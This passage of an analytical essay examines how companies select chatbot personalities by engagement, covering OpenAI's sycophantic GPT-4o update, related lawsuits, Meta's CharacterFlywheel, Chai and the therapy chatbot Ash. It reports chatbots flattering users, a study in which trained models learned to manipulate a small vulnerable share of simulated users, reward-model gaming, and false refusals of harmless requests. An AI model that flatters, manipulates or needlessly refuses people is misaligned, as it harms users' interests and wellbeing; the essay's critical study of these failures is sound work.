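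If so, OpenAI can't have been correcting a simple mistake about what most users wanted. It partly blamed its focus on short-term feedback, which suggests that people would eventually have disliked HH. But it also wrote that it was responsible for interpreting user feedback correctly, and that HH behaved in a way OpenAI's rules discouraged. The second reason would apply even if users had stayed happy. It depends on a view about how a chatbot should treat people, which OpenAI could not have got from the A/B test.

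The test was also poorly suited to finding rare harms. After August 2025, OpenAI analyzed a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07% of users, equivalent to about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. This figure has no comparison group, so it doesn't show that ChatGPT caused any of these cases. At that rate, an A/B test with 10,000 users per arm would include about seven such people in each arm. If a new personality doubled the number to fourteen, the standard error of the difference would be about √(7 + 14), or 4.6 people. The seven extra cases would be only 1.5 standard errors from zero, so the company would probably attribute them to chance.

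With 100,000 users per arm, the same doubling would mean 140 cases against 70, nearly five standard errors apart. A larger sample would have helped only if someone was counting the cases, and nobody was in the spring of 2025. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's investigations team looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress. A person in crisis who talked to ChatGPT for hours every day would have looked like a satisfied customer in the usage figures, just as Bing's frustrated searchers had.

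### The version that came back

OpenAI told users that it had restored an earlier version with "more balanced behavior". The Times investigation identifies this version as GG, which the company had released in late March.

GG was probably less sycophantic than HH, but it was still sycophantic. After the HH launch, Altman wrote on X that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic and annoying. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these updates included GG. The company kept GG because reverting to an earlier version would have meant losing gains in mathematics, science and coding. The default personality was therefore partly a by-product of a decision about other abilities. A company could avoid this by separating personality from other abilities, but that is hard when the same round of training changes both.

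There had been other signs of trouble before HH. In March, Altman and other leaders received a wave of emails from people who had been having extraordinary conversations with ChatGPT. They wrote that it understood them as no person ever had and was explaining mysteries of the universe. Altman asked several senior colleagues to look into it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said the emails put the new behavior "on our radar".

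Some people continued to have such conversations throughout the spring and summer, and a few came to serious harm. The Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. Journalists collected these cases individually, and some of the people might have become ill anyway, so the cases can't establish how often ChatGPT caused a crisis or which version was worst. They do suggest that withdrawing HH left much of the risk in place. Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in April, had begun talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March, before OpenAI released HH to the public. In August, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which was less validating.

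HH's flattery was so blatant that users noticed it within hours. GG's was milder, and the public outcry did not force the company to withdraw it. Public complaint therefore seems to be a coarse check on a chatbot's personality. It corrects obvious, embarrassing faults faster than faults that many people enjoy.

### What OpenAI promised to change

The most important promise in OpenAI's May account was that problems with a model's behavior, including its personality, could block a launch. The company committed to blocking a model on the basis of staff judgment or imperfect measurements, even when the A/B test looked good. It also said that it would

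- add tests for sycophancy to the launch process;
- introduce, in some cases, an "alpha" phase in which volunteers try a model before release and comment on it directly;
- give more weight to hands-on testing; and
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

In its first post, OpenAI had also promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and to let people choose from several default personalities. It wrote that no single default could suit all 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week.

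The blocking rule addresses what went wrong with HH. In April, the Model Behavior team judged the model independently within the company, a little like the separate editorial boards of the two Atlanta newspapers, but its doubts did not stop the launch. Letting such a judgment block a launch gives the company a second criterion for selecting models, though the rule's strength depends on who applies it. If the managers who want to launch a model also decide whether the staff's concerns are serious enough to block it, they can repeat the April decision under the new rule.

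Testing for sycophancy should make another sycophantic update less likely, but it won't reveal faults that nobody has thought to test for, and OpenAI conceded that its evaluations would not catch everything. The alpha phase is more promising because volunteers can describe what bothers them, including things that no metric covers, though they are a poor guide to how many people will return.

OpenAI continued to measure return visits. By November 2025 it described its aim as "healthy engagement". Its spokesperson, Hannah Wong, told the Times that the company was building ChatGPT to help users thrive and reach their goals, and that it also watched whether they came back, because this showed that the product was useful enough to return to. That inference is reasonable for many products, but it is risky for OpenAI to rely on it alone, because HH had brought more people back each day and the company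 still concluded that launching it was wrong.

The pressure to increase usage also continued. In October 2025, Turley told employees that the newer, safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users and that OpenAI faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen. A memo linked to the message set a goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year. Anyone who wanted to block a popular personality would therefore still have had to argue against a change that could help meet the company's goal. The goal doesn't show that OpenAI broke its promises, since a chatbot can gain users by being more useful.

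### What the lawsuits allege

Many users and families have sued OpenAI over harm they attribute to ChatGPT, and some of their claims concern sycophancy. In November 2025, two legal groups filed lawsuits in California for six adults and one teenager, four of whom had died by suicide (Fortune, 2025). The lawsuits allege that OpenAI knowingly released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic and psychologically manipulative.

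This claim resembles the story of HH but is broader. GPT-4o first appeared in ChatGPT in May 2024, almost a year before HH. Evidence that staff doubted HH would not prove that anyone had given similar warnings about the original model.

*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes a lawsuit that eight state attorneys general filed against OpenAI on October 14, 2026. Florida had sued the company in June. The eight states' main accusation is that OpenAI claimed its products were safe when they were harmful. They cite the sycophancy of some models, and the models' imitation of human emotion, as evidence that the company worked to manipulate users, raise engagement and build dependence. OpenAI's account of HH supports part of this, since the company admits that it launched a sycophantic model because it was popular. The account does not show that OpenAI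 intended to manipulate anyone.

The courts have so far dealt mainly with procedure. In February 2026, a California court brought together twelve cases, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). In April, a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a separate suit over a man who killed his mother and then himself, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The ruling depended on how far that suit overlapped with the state cases. In August, the judge in the California proceeding approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). None of these decisions settled whether ChatGPT's personality had harmed anyone.

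By December 1, 2026, the California proceeding had grown to 33 lawsuits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would shield the company from the stricter standards of product liability law. The families argue that it is a product and that design choices such as putting emotional intimacy ahead of safety are defects. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (2026) describes the families as still waiting to learn whether the company is legally responsible.

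The newer cases also involve more than GPT-4o's April update. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents several plaintiffs, announced a suit over the death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib in April 2026, almost a year after OpenAI withdrew HH. If his family's allegations are true, the problem wasn't confined to one badly chosen version.

Liability could eventually provide some of the incentives that people expect from competition. If courts make a developer pay for harm that its personality tests don't measure, it has a reason to measure that harm, even if it has no rivals. But lawsuits are slow. OpenAI withdrew HH in days, while more than a year after the first of these cases, the parties are still arguing about which body of law applies.

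### Who caught the error

On a charitable reading, the episode was a correctable fault in measurement. OpenAI added a reward signal, gave it too much influence and lacked a test that would have detected the effect. It noticed the problem within three days, restored the previous version, identified the likely cause and published a quite self-critical account. Any company that experiments a lot will sometimes launch a bad version, and a quick reversal limits the damage.

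A less charitable reading is that OpenAI had trouble recognizing problems that its own criterion missed. It launched HH because the numbers were good, even though its staff had told it that something was wrong and it had written rules against the behavior. It then went back to a version that its chief executive also considered too sycophantic.

The first reading fits HH fairly well, because the company already had the evidence and needed only to heed it. The second fits GG better, because the company knew about the fault but kept the version for its other strengths, and its figures largely missed the people most at risk. Better measurement would have helped in both cases, but only if the company had also been willing to give up something it valued.

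The Model Behavior team noticed the problem with HH first, and users then complained too much for OpenAI to ignore it. Neither OpenAI nor the Times credits a competitor with exposing the fault or suggests that customers left for one. HH was available so briefly that the company could hardly have measured such a loss. On this evidence, OpenAI needed to give its own staff's judgment more authority before the launch and pay attention to complaints afterward, but it did not need a rival to discover that HH was a mistake.

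Still, competitors may have had an indirect effect. Users who complain about a product have more influence if they can leave, and OpenAI knew that they could. Anthropic had also already built a test for the same concern when OpenAI had not, although OpenAI could have built one at any time. But OpenAI cared so much about daily return partly because it was competing for users. We can't separate these effects, because we can't observe what would have happened in April 2025 if OpenAI had had no rivals.

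## Meta's social chat models: fifteen versions selected for engagement

In April 2025 OpenAI compared a handful of finished candidates and launched the winner. By then, Meta had been running similar comparisons repeatedly for more than a year, with engagement as its stated goal. *CharacterFlywheel* describes fifteen successive versions of Meta's social chat model, which plays characters that people create and share on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, mostly for entertainment and companionship. Meta tested seven versions before the public launch in July 2024 and released eight more by the following spring.

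### One turn of the cycle

After releasing a version, Meta collects conversations from its live traffic, filters them for privacy and safety, and reduces the number of near-duplicates. No character may account for more than 3% of the conversations, so a few popular characters can't dominate the training.

Trained annotators read these conversations, or chat with the characters, and rank pairs of responses by how engaging they are. Meta uses the rankings to train a reward model that predicts which response an annotator would prefer. It also trains smaller models on user signals, such as whether the user replies within ten minutes or leaves a thumbs-up. Meta relies mostly on the annotators' preferences because user signals are noisy.

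Meta then retrains the chat model. For each prompt, candidate models write several responses, and Meta keeps the highest-scoring one as a training example if its score passes a threshold. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring responses more likely. Meta runs a seven-day A/B test of the best candidate, with about 10% of traffic receiving the new model and another 10% keeping the current one. Once Meta releases the new version, its conversations provide data for the next cycle.

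### Breadth and depth

Meta judges each test by two engagement proxies. Breadth is the average share of days on which a user engages with the chatbot at all. With n users in an arm and D days in the test,

breadth = (1/n) × Σᵢ (days on which user i engaged / D).

Depth is the amount of engagement per active user. If Sᵢ is user i's total over the week, such as the number of messages sent, then

depth = Σᵢ Sᵢ / (number of users with Sᵢ > 0).

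The lift is the percentage by which the new model's figure exceeds the current model's.

Depth can rise when users leave, because it excludes people who never engage. Suppose that half of 100 users chat every day and send 20 messages each in a week, while the other half chat on one day and send 2 each. Depth is 1,100/100, or 11 messages. If a new version drives away ten of the occasional users, depth rises 9% to 1,080/90, or 12, although nobody has sent an extra message. Breadth would fall by 2.5%, so a company needs to read the two figures together.

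### Eight live tests

The table gives the lifts and win rates for the eight versions after launch. A version's win rate is how often the reward model scored its responses higher than those of the previous version. A win rate of 50% means that each version's responses scored higher equally often.

| Version | Released | Breadth lift | Depth lift | Win rate, user traffic | Win rate, internal traffic |
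|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Aug 2024 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | Sep 2024 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | Sep 2024 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | Oct 2024 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | Nov 2024 | +0.05% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | Jan 2025 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | Feb 2025 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | Mar 2025 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

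Meta reports that seven of the eight versions gained on both breadth and depth. In its detailed figures, each measure rose in seven versions, but only six gained on both. Version 8 lost a little breadth, though the loss was well within what chance could produce, and version 12 lost depth. Four versions (10, 11, 13 and 14) had statistically significant gains on both measures.

The results are still impressive. Together, the eight versions would have raised breadth by about 21% and depth by about 74% if every lift had lasted and each test had compared a version with the one before it. The true effect is probably smaller, because a one-week test can't distinguish lasting interest from curiosity about something new. Meta cautions that its models don't account for all the growth in engagement over the period.

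Some of the gains came from pictures rather than personality. Version 9 introduced pictures on request, which raised breadth by 1.7% over a text-only model, about the same as the version's total gain. In version 10 the chatbot began sending pictures unprompted, and Meta considers this the main reason for that version's gain. The later versions are better evidence that a company can raise engagement by changing how a chatbot talks.

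### How version 12 failed

Version 12 got the reward model's highest scores of the eight versions on user traffic. Its win rate was 70.7% there, but 43.7% on internal traffic, which came from testers and specialists working with Meta. In the A/B test, engagement breadth hardly changed and engagement depth fell by 2.9%.

Meta's explanation is overfitting. A reward model learns from a limited set of conversations, so its scores are unreliable for responses unlike those it was trained on. It scores some of those responses too high, and training then favors them. Beyond a certain point, training harder for high scores mostly produces responses that the reward model overrates.

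Meta responded by capping the win rate at 65%, with 60% as the ideal, and by treating a large gap between the two win rates as a warning. *CharacterFlywheel* reports that versions 13 to 15 stayed within these limits and that engagement recovered. But version 14's win rate on user traffic was 68.1%, and it had the largest gain in breadth of any version. (Its win rate was 64% under a second reward model, which compares two responses side by side, so Meta may have meant that figure.) A strict ceiling would have ruled out two of the best versions, 14 and 11, the latter of which was released before the rule with a win rate of 66.5% and raised depth by 18.2%.

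The gap between the win rates looks more useful. It was 27 points for version 12, 11 for version 14 and 3 for version 11. But one failure in eight versions is too little evidence to set either threshold confidently, and Meta needed the live test to learn that version 12 had failed.

### A search that stays close to home

Meta's researchers compare engagement to the height of an unmapped landscape. In each cycle, they measure engagement around the current model, estimate the slope, and take a modest step uphill. This local search works only if similar personalities produce similar engagement.

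The readings also go out of date quickly. A reward model trained on data up to late September 2024 chose the response that annotators preferred 72.5% of the time on September's batch of existing conversations, but only 57.2% of the time on October's. For conversations that annotators held themselves, its accuracy fell from 60.8% to 50.3%, about the level of chance.

Recent data are therefore valuable. Meta trained two models from the same starting point, one on prompts from the latest model's traffic and the other on prompts from earlier versions. In an A/B test, the model trained on recent prompts scored 10.6% higher on depth and 1.6% higher on breadth. But recent prompts come from people using the current version, so anyone who tried the chatbot, disliked its manner and left will have little influence on later versions.

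A company that works this way can refine a personality well and still miss a better one. Said (2016), in *Four pitfalls of hill climbing*, explains this problem of local maxima. A company that improves a product in small steps may reach a point where every small change makes it worse, although a quite different product would do better. In an invented example, a chatbot's candor is rated from 0 to 10, and engagement has one peak at 3 and a higher one at 8. A company that starts at 2 and moves one point at a time will stop at 3, because to reach 8 it would have to go through several versions that performed worse.

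A rival that happened to start at 7 would find the higher peak in one step. This is a good reason to want several companies searching, as long as they start from different places, but one company could also start searches from several places. Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2018), in *A/B Testing*, show that the best way to experiment depends on whether most gains come from typical ideas or from rare, large successes. Small samples are enough to detect large successes, so if a very different personality would be one, Meta could look for it with test groups much smaller than 10% of its traffic. *CharacterFlywheel* describes no such attempt, though its method would allow one.

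### What happened to the chatbot's manner

The process did improve several things that users want. People who design a character expect it to stay in character, and early versions often failed to. In conversations where testers mildly challenged the chatbot, version 2 broke the character's instructions in 26.6% of responses, and version 8 did so in 5.8%. On a standard test of following instructions, the chatbot's score rose from 59.2% in version 2 to 84.8% in version 7. The Llama model that Meta built on scores 87.5% on the same test, so by that measure the chatbot was mostly catching up to the model it was built on.

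Without needing a competitor, Meta also reduced false refusals, in which the chatbot declines a harmless request, and made the chatbot better at matching the user's language. On internal prompts, false refusals fell from 19.6% in the first version to 14.6% in the last. Meta gives inconsistent figures for user traffic: a fall from over 20% to under 5% in the text, but from 48.8% in version 9 to 20.4% in version 15 in the table. Both show a large improvement. Between versions 13 and 15, the chatbot went from matching a Spanish speaker's language 58% of the time to 98%.

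The changes in tone are harder to judge. The share of responses with positive sentiment rose from 47% in version 1 to 63% in version 8, the last version with a reported figure. The share free of preachiness (moralizing or lecturing) rose from 76% in version 4 to 95% in version 11. Meta's text describes a sharp rise in emoji use in versions 11 and 12, but its table shows emoji in about 16% of responses in those versions, down from 28% in version 1.

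A smaller experiment with emoji shows how a chatbot's habits can reinforce themselves. Meta hid all emoji from the reward model so it could not reward their use. The average number of emoji per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the chatbot was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversations it trained on.

Meta lists eleven measures of the chatbot's responses, covering traits such as length, formatting, tone and refusals, but none of flattery or dependence. A response that called a weak business plan brilliant would probably do well on the three measures closest to flattery, since it would be positive, cooperative and not preachy. A response that pointed out the plan's flaws could do worse on all three. Dependence would show up only as more days of use and more messages, which Meta counts as success.

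Meta's researchers knew about the risk of flattery. They found that users tend to leave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattering pleasantries are common, and they likened the result to the sycophancy that OpenAI had found in ChatGPT. Partly for this reason, they kept models of user signals out of reinforcement learning and used them only to help choose training examples. This removes one source of sycophancy, but annotators who rank responses by how engaging they are may like flattery too.

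Safety checks are, in principle, a separate criterion from engagement. Every new version has to pass automated tests and a review in which people try to provoke bad behavior. In August 2025, Reuters reported on an internal Meta document that set out what its chatbots were allowed to say, including sexually suggestive remarks to children. According to Common Dreams, current and former employees told Reuters that the document reflected the company's emphasis on boosting engagement. It is unclear how closely those rules matched the safety tests for these models. If the aim of boosting engagement shapes both the safety rules and the choice of model, passing the safety tests is a less independent check.

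### Hearts and goodbyes

Han and colleagues, also at Meta, trained a model directly on one user signal, the heart emoji. They chose hearts partly because hearts correlated with retention. A user whose share of hearted messages on the first day was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of being active in the second week. But people who already like a chatbot will leave more hearts and return more often, so a model that earns more hearts won't necessarily bring more people back.

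Before training a chatbot on their reward model, the researchers checked it against ten earlier models. Its average score for each model had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts found in A/B tests. But it was poor at distinguishing true responses from false ones, so the researchers expected it to improve only tone and style.

The three-way production test compared versions whose reward for hearts had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. The weights for helpfulness and safety were fixed at 0.7 and 0.3. Hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support and companionship. The word "bye" appeared in 0.72% of responses from the version with no weight on hearts, 2.0% with the moderate weight and 2.8% with the heavy one. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version that wasn't. The heavily weighted version repeated its goodbyes most often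 when the user's message was unclear, for example when it was gibberish.

In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart. The A/B test did not expose the problem because it measured hearts, and the version that said goodbye too often had won. The researchers found the problem by reading conversations. A test of depth might well have caught it, since people have little reason to continue talking to a chatbot that keeps saying goodbye. But selecting for depth rewards a chatbot for keeping users talking when they would be better off stopping.

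### Two ways for the numbers to mislead

Version 12 failed because the reward model no longer predicted engagement. The model's scores rose while people chatted less. An A/B test is a good remedy for this because it measures what users do instead of predicting it. Meta found the error within a week of testing, changed its training and had a much better version about six weeks later, without help from a rival.

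OpenAI's HH failed in a different way. It flattered users, and they came back more often even though it wasn't serving their interests. An A/B test judged by engagement cannot reveal this failure, because a chatbot that helps people and one that exploits them can raise engagement equally. Meta's results are ambiguous for the same reason. The 19.4% rise in depth in version 13 might reflect funnier characters and better stories, or lonely people finding it harder to stop.

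Other research suggests that the second failure is a real danger. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that conversations with Claude received thumbs-up ratings at an above-average rate when they had moderate or severe potential to disempower users in ways they would regret. This could mean that short-term approval is a poor guide to people's interests. It could also mean, as the study acknowledges, that many people sincerely want to defer to a chatbot.

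The harm may also fall on very few people. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of these users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. Because the users were simulated, the study shows that such training can produce this behavior but not how often it does so in real products. Still, an A/B test could count this kind of harm as a success. If a new version made 2% of typical users so dependent that they sent twice as many messages, and changed nothing for anyone else, depth would rise by about 2% and the company would record a small improvement.

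To detect this failure, a company has to measure something besides engagement. *Position* (2026) recommends asking willing users about their well-being days or weeks later, using established questionnaires and questions about the decision they discussed. It also recommends tests over several conversations to see whether a chatbot increases regret, entrenches a belief or deepens reliance. Some companies already use a simpler safeguard. The developer of Ash, a mental health chatbot, rejects candidates that do worse on tests of sycophancy or safety before it compares retention, according to *SAGE* (2026).

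Meta could adopt all of these measures even if it had no competitors. Acting on them would be harder, because a manager might have to reject a version based on what some users said about it a month later, even though it had raised depth by 19%.

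## Chai and Ash: two chatbots tuned to bring users back

Chai selected chatbots by how much people used them before Meta did. Its app offers characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional figures, and in 2023 it published a method simpler than Meta's. Irvine and colleagues wrote that the inherent goal of such chatbots is to be engaging and entertaining, so they didn't need to show that long conversations had any further benefit. Slingshot AI, which makes the mental health chatbot Ash, also selects for return visits, but it hopes that people who return will feel better, and it rejects candidates that fail certain checks.

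### Chai: a reply as the label for a good response

Paying annotators to rank responses is slow and expensive, so Chai labeled responses by what users did. In the simplest version, it counted a response as good if the user replied and bad if the conversation ended there. In a second version, it counted a response as bad if the user pressed the button to ask for a different one.

Chai then trained a small reward model to predict these labels. For each user message, the chatbot wrote four responses, the reward model scored them, and the user saw the one with the highest score. The chatbot stayed the same. Choosing among sixteen responses lengthened conversations by a further 14%, but it cost more and slowed replies, and adding one second of delay shortened conversations by 3%.

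Adding a reward model to the chatbot lengthened conversations by up to 70% and raised day-30 retention by more than 30%. The retention gain grew over the month, so novelty alone probably doesn't explain it.

The most useful result comes from a thirty-day test of three reward models, which differed only in what they predicted.

| The reward model predicts that the user will | Conversation length | Day-30 retention |
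|---|---|---|
| continue the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| not ask for a different response | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| do both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The model with the largest increase in conversation length had the smallest increase in retention. Each retention figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so the ranking is uncertain, but conversation length was clearly a poor guide to retention here. Chai usually screens candidates by conversation length as a shortcut. Had it done so in this case, it would have chosen the first model over the second within a day and not learned that the second probably kept more users.

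In *Blending Is All You Need*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe a later experiment that combined three models by picking one at random to write each response. The mixture beat OpenAI's much larger GPT-3.5 on both retention and engagement. This supports in-house testing, since Chai found a good combination using only its own users. But outside developers originally built two of the three models, Pygmalion and Vicuna, so Chai relied on others for much of the variety it selected from.

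Lu and colleagues also conceded that retention may not match what is truly of interest. They replaced it with the average time each visiting user spent in the app, which is another measure of engagement.

### Ash: instructions rewritten by AI agents

Slingshot had raised $93 million by the time it released Ash in July 2025, according to Tech Brew's *This well-funded chatbot wants to be your therapist* (2025). The company trained Ash on psychotherapy data with identifying details removed. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) describes a separate classifier that checks for suicide risk and shows users a banner with crisis resources.

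*SAGE* describes how Slingshot revised Ash's system prompt over eight cycles. In each cycle, AI agents searched recent conversations for habits that seemed to put users off. They wrote and ran code to count how common each habit was, then drafted new instructions to correct it. This took about an hour and cost $66 on average. Clinical experts reviewed the drafts and approved one to three of them. Slingshot then tested these against the current version for about 48 hours, measuring day-1 retention.

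To choose a new version, Slingshot first drops any candidate that does worse than the current version on automated checks for unsafe responses or sycophancy. It then promotes the remaining candidate with the largest gain in retention, or keeps the current version if none shows a gain.

In the fourth cycle, one candidate included an instruction for Ash to be briefer. Its retention result was acceptable, but Slingshot barred it at the first step because 13.8% of its messages were sycophantic, compared with 2.7% for the current version. It is unclear whether the candidate would otherwise have won, but the check detected sycophancy, which OpenAI's launch process had no test for in April 2025.

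| Cycle | Change promoted | Measured gain in day-1 retention | Chance of a real gain | Gain after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First agent-written prompt | +5.9% | 88% | +1.6% |
| 2 | Slower pace in the first session | +2.5% | 82% | +1.5% |
| 3 | None | – | – | – |
| 4 | Pacing of emotional depth, no jargon | +1.5% | 63% | +1.1% |
| 5 | Honesty over agreeableness | +5.1% | 98% | +2.6% |
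| 6 | A distinctive writing voice | +1.8% | 77% | +1.3% |
| 7 | More variety between turns | +3.1% | 92% | +1.9% |
| 8 | Helping users build an identity | +6.5% | 98% | +2.5% |

In the fifth cycle, a change meant to make Ash more honest had the largest corrected gain. This is encouraging because it suggests that retention and honesty don't always conflict.

Some of the other changes involve disagreements about how to help people. Under the final instructions, Ash should never take a conversation deeper than the user has. If someone complains that their dog keeps peeing on the floor, Ash should discuss the dog and not suggest that the frustration is really about losing control. This seems sensible in that case, but a therapist may sometimes need to raise what a client is avoiding. People may well prefer the gentler approach the next day, even if the other would help them more over six months.

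### Why a 29.4% gain shrank to 13.2%

Compounding the measured gains in the table gives a 29.4% rise in next-day retention. Slingshot's researchers lowered this estimate to 13.2% to correct for the winner's curse. When a company picks the best of several noisy results, part of the winner's measured gain is usually luck, so the measurement overstates the true gain.

Suppose three candidates would each raise retention by 1%, but chance shifts the measurements by −3, 0 and +3 points, so they appear to change retention by −2%, +1% and +4%. The company promotes the third and records a gain of 4%, although either of the others would have done equally well. If this happened in eight cycles, the company would calculate a total gain of 37% (1.04⁸), while the true gain would be 8% (1.01⁸).

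The correction pulls each measured gain toward the average for all 19 candidates that Slingshot tested, which was 1.02%. Noisier measurements move further. If s is the standard error of a candidate's measured gain, then

corrected gain = 1.02 + b × (measured gain − 1.02), where b = 1.88² / (1.88² + s²).

The 1.88 is an estimate of how much the candidates' true effects vary. In the first cycle the standard error, s, was 5.0, so the measured gain kept only 12% of its distance from the average (b = 0.12) and shrank from 5.9% to 1.6%. In the seventh cycle s was 2.2, and the measured gain kept 43% of its distance.

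Only the fifth and eighth cycles passed the 95% threshold individually. That is weak evidence, since among 19 useless candidates, about one would pass by chance. The case for a real improvement depends on the whole series, for which Slingshot's researchers give a 95% interval of 4.4% to 22.7%.

That interval is probably too narrow, because it doesn't include the uncertainty in the average of 1.02%. With 19 candidates measured this noisily, the average has a standard error of roughly 0.8 points. If the true average were zero, the same correction would give a total gain of about 7.6%. Some gain is still likely, but its size is quite uncertain.

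A direct comparison of the first and last versions would have been better evidence, but Slingshot kept no users on the original instructions because its policy forbids leaving people with a version it strongly believes is worse. Next-day retention across the whole app rose by 13.7% over the same period, but the app was also changing in other ways, so the researchers rightly don't count the rise as confirmation.

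### Does coming back mean getting better?

Slingshot's researchers acknowledge that retention is not their ultimate goal, but they give three reasons for using it. Clinical surveys burden users, and many stop answering them, whereas the app records return visits automatically. People who use Ash more also tend to improve more. And people have to come back before Ash can help them much.

The last reason is somewhat persuasive. *Engagement Phenotypes for a Sample of 102,684 AI Mental Health Chatbot Users* (Wolfe, Su and colleagues, 2026) classed 52% of Ash's users as early dropouts. Some of them may have got what they needed, but a chatbot that loses half its users early probably fails many people it could have helped.

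Wolfe and colleagues used a model to predict depression scores for 23,813 Ash users. The heaviest users' predicted scores improved by 0.54 standard deviations, and the early dropouts' by 0.13. This difference doesn't show that using Ash more caused the improvement, because the researchers did not assign anyone to use it more. People who are already recovering may have more energy to keep using an app, and people who find it useless leave. Either would produce the same pattern even if extra use did nothing.

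A smaller study suggests that the pattern reverses for many users. *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) followed 299 adults with at least moderate depression or anxiety. Depression fell considerably on average, but the study had no control group, and the researchers classed 57% of participants as non-responders. Among people who improved, one standard deviation more use went with a change about 0.5 points better on a 27-point depression scale, and among the few who improved rapidly, about 2 points better. Among non-responders, it went with a change 0.8 points worse.

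This doesn't show that Ash harmed them, since people may turn to it more in bad weeks. But it means a new version could raise day-1 retention by bringing back more people who are struggling and not getting help.

The type of use seems to matter as well. Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues (2026), in *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI*, surveyed 1,284 new users at the start and after four weeks. The number of days on which people used Ash predicted their life satisfaction, relationships, sleep and days spent out of the house at the second survey, but the number of messages they sent predicted none of these. Slingshot therefore has some reason to prefer return visits over conversation length, the measure Chai uses.

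But the relationship was very weak. Each measure of use explained less than 1.2% of the remaining differences between people on any of these outcomes. Ten more days of use was associated with life satisfaction about 0.27 points higher on a scale from 0 to 10. The study also left out anyone who didn't complete the second survey, and half of those who did had used Ash on at least 19 of the 28 days. Slingshot employees took part in all three studies.

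Even a strong association between return visits and benefit might not hold once the company selects for retention. Suppose people now return mostly because a conversation helped them. If a new version ended each conversation by promising an intriguing insight tomorrow, more people would come back without having received any more help, and a check for sycophancy would probably not flag the promise. The old association came from users who had no such reason to return, so it would be weak evidence that users of the new version benefit.

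The objection to surveys is fair for a 48-hour test, because symptoms change too slowly, but it is less convincing for the program as a whole. Slingshot would need roughly 1,600 respondents in each arm to detect a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between the original and final versions, about half the typical improvement that Van Swearingen and colleagues found. That sample would be about two and a half times as large as theirs. The company would also have to follow up with people who had left, since a version that drives away its unhappiest users would otherwise look better than it is. Controlled trials of chatbot use and well-being have run such surveys over several weeks.

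### Engagement alone, or engagement within limits

Chai's method would promote a flattering chatbot if flattery kept people talking, while Slingshot's would reject it, at least if the flattery were frequent enough for the automated check to detect. This is a substantial improvement, and it didn't require a competitor. Among the versions Slingshot promoted, unsafe responses never exceeded 0.04% of messages, and sycophancy stayed between about 1.6% and 2.7%.

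The limits only cover faults that Slingshot has chosen to measure. The automated checks test for unsafe responses and sycophancy, but not for dependence on the chatbot or a lack of clinical improvement. The clinicians who review candidates could object to such problems, but they see the instructions before anyone has used them. Each candidate also only has to match the version before it, so a fault that grew slightly in every cycle could pass eight checks in a row. Sycophancy showed no such drift, but comparing each candidate with the original version would be safer.

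Slingshot also sets the limits itself, and it can loosen them if they drive away too many users. Van Swearingen and colleagues describe chatbots built for mental health as learning from signals of health improvement, in addition to or instead of how much people use them. That may be true of how Slingshot trains Ash's underlying model, but the company did not directly use health improvement to choose between sets of instructions.

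Slingshot's researchers acknowledge in *SAGE* that because the agents learn from existing conversations, they mostly refine what Ash already does, and any really new approach has to come from elsewhere. This is the most important limitation for the question of whether rivals are needed. The researchers suggest that experts in the field could supply new approaches. A competitor with a different idea of therapy could too, and it would not need to persuade Slingshot to try it.

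## Controlled studies of approval, use and well-being

Slingshot's studies could not show whether return visits meant that Ash was helping. A trial that randomly assigns people to different chatbots can show whether one helps them more than another, as long as it measures something besides use. Researchers have run several such trials since 2025. The results suggest that users' approval is a rather poor guide to what is good for them, although the measured harm to a typical user has been small.

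### Why people keep doing what they would rather stop

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) describes a party guest who empties a bowl of potato chips. The guest may love chips, or may hope the host will move the bowl out of reach. A host who looks only at how much the guest ate can't tell which, and might make matters worse by refilling the bowl, though refilling it would be fine if it held salad.

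Kleinberg and colleagues model each user as two decision-makers. An impulsive self takes the next item whenever it appeals in the moment. A reflective self looks ahead and decides whether to visit, and whether to stay when the next item doesn't interest the impulsive self. They had social media in mind, but an item could equally be a chatbot's reply.

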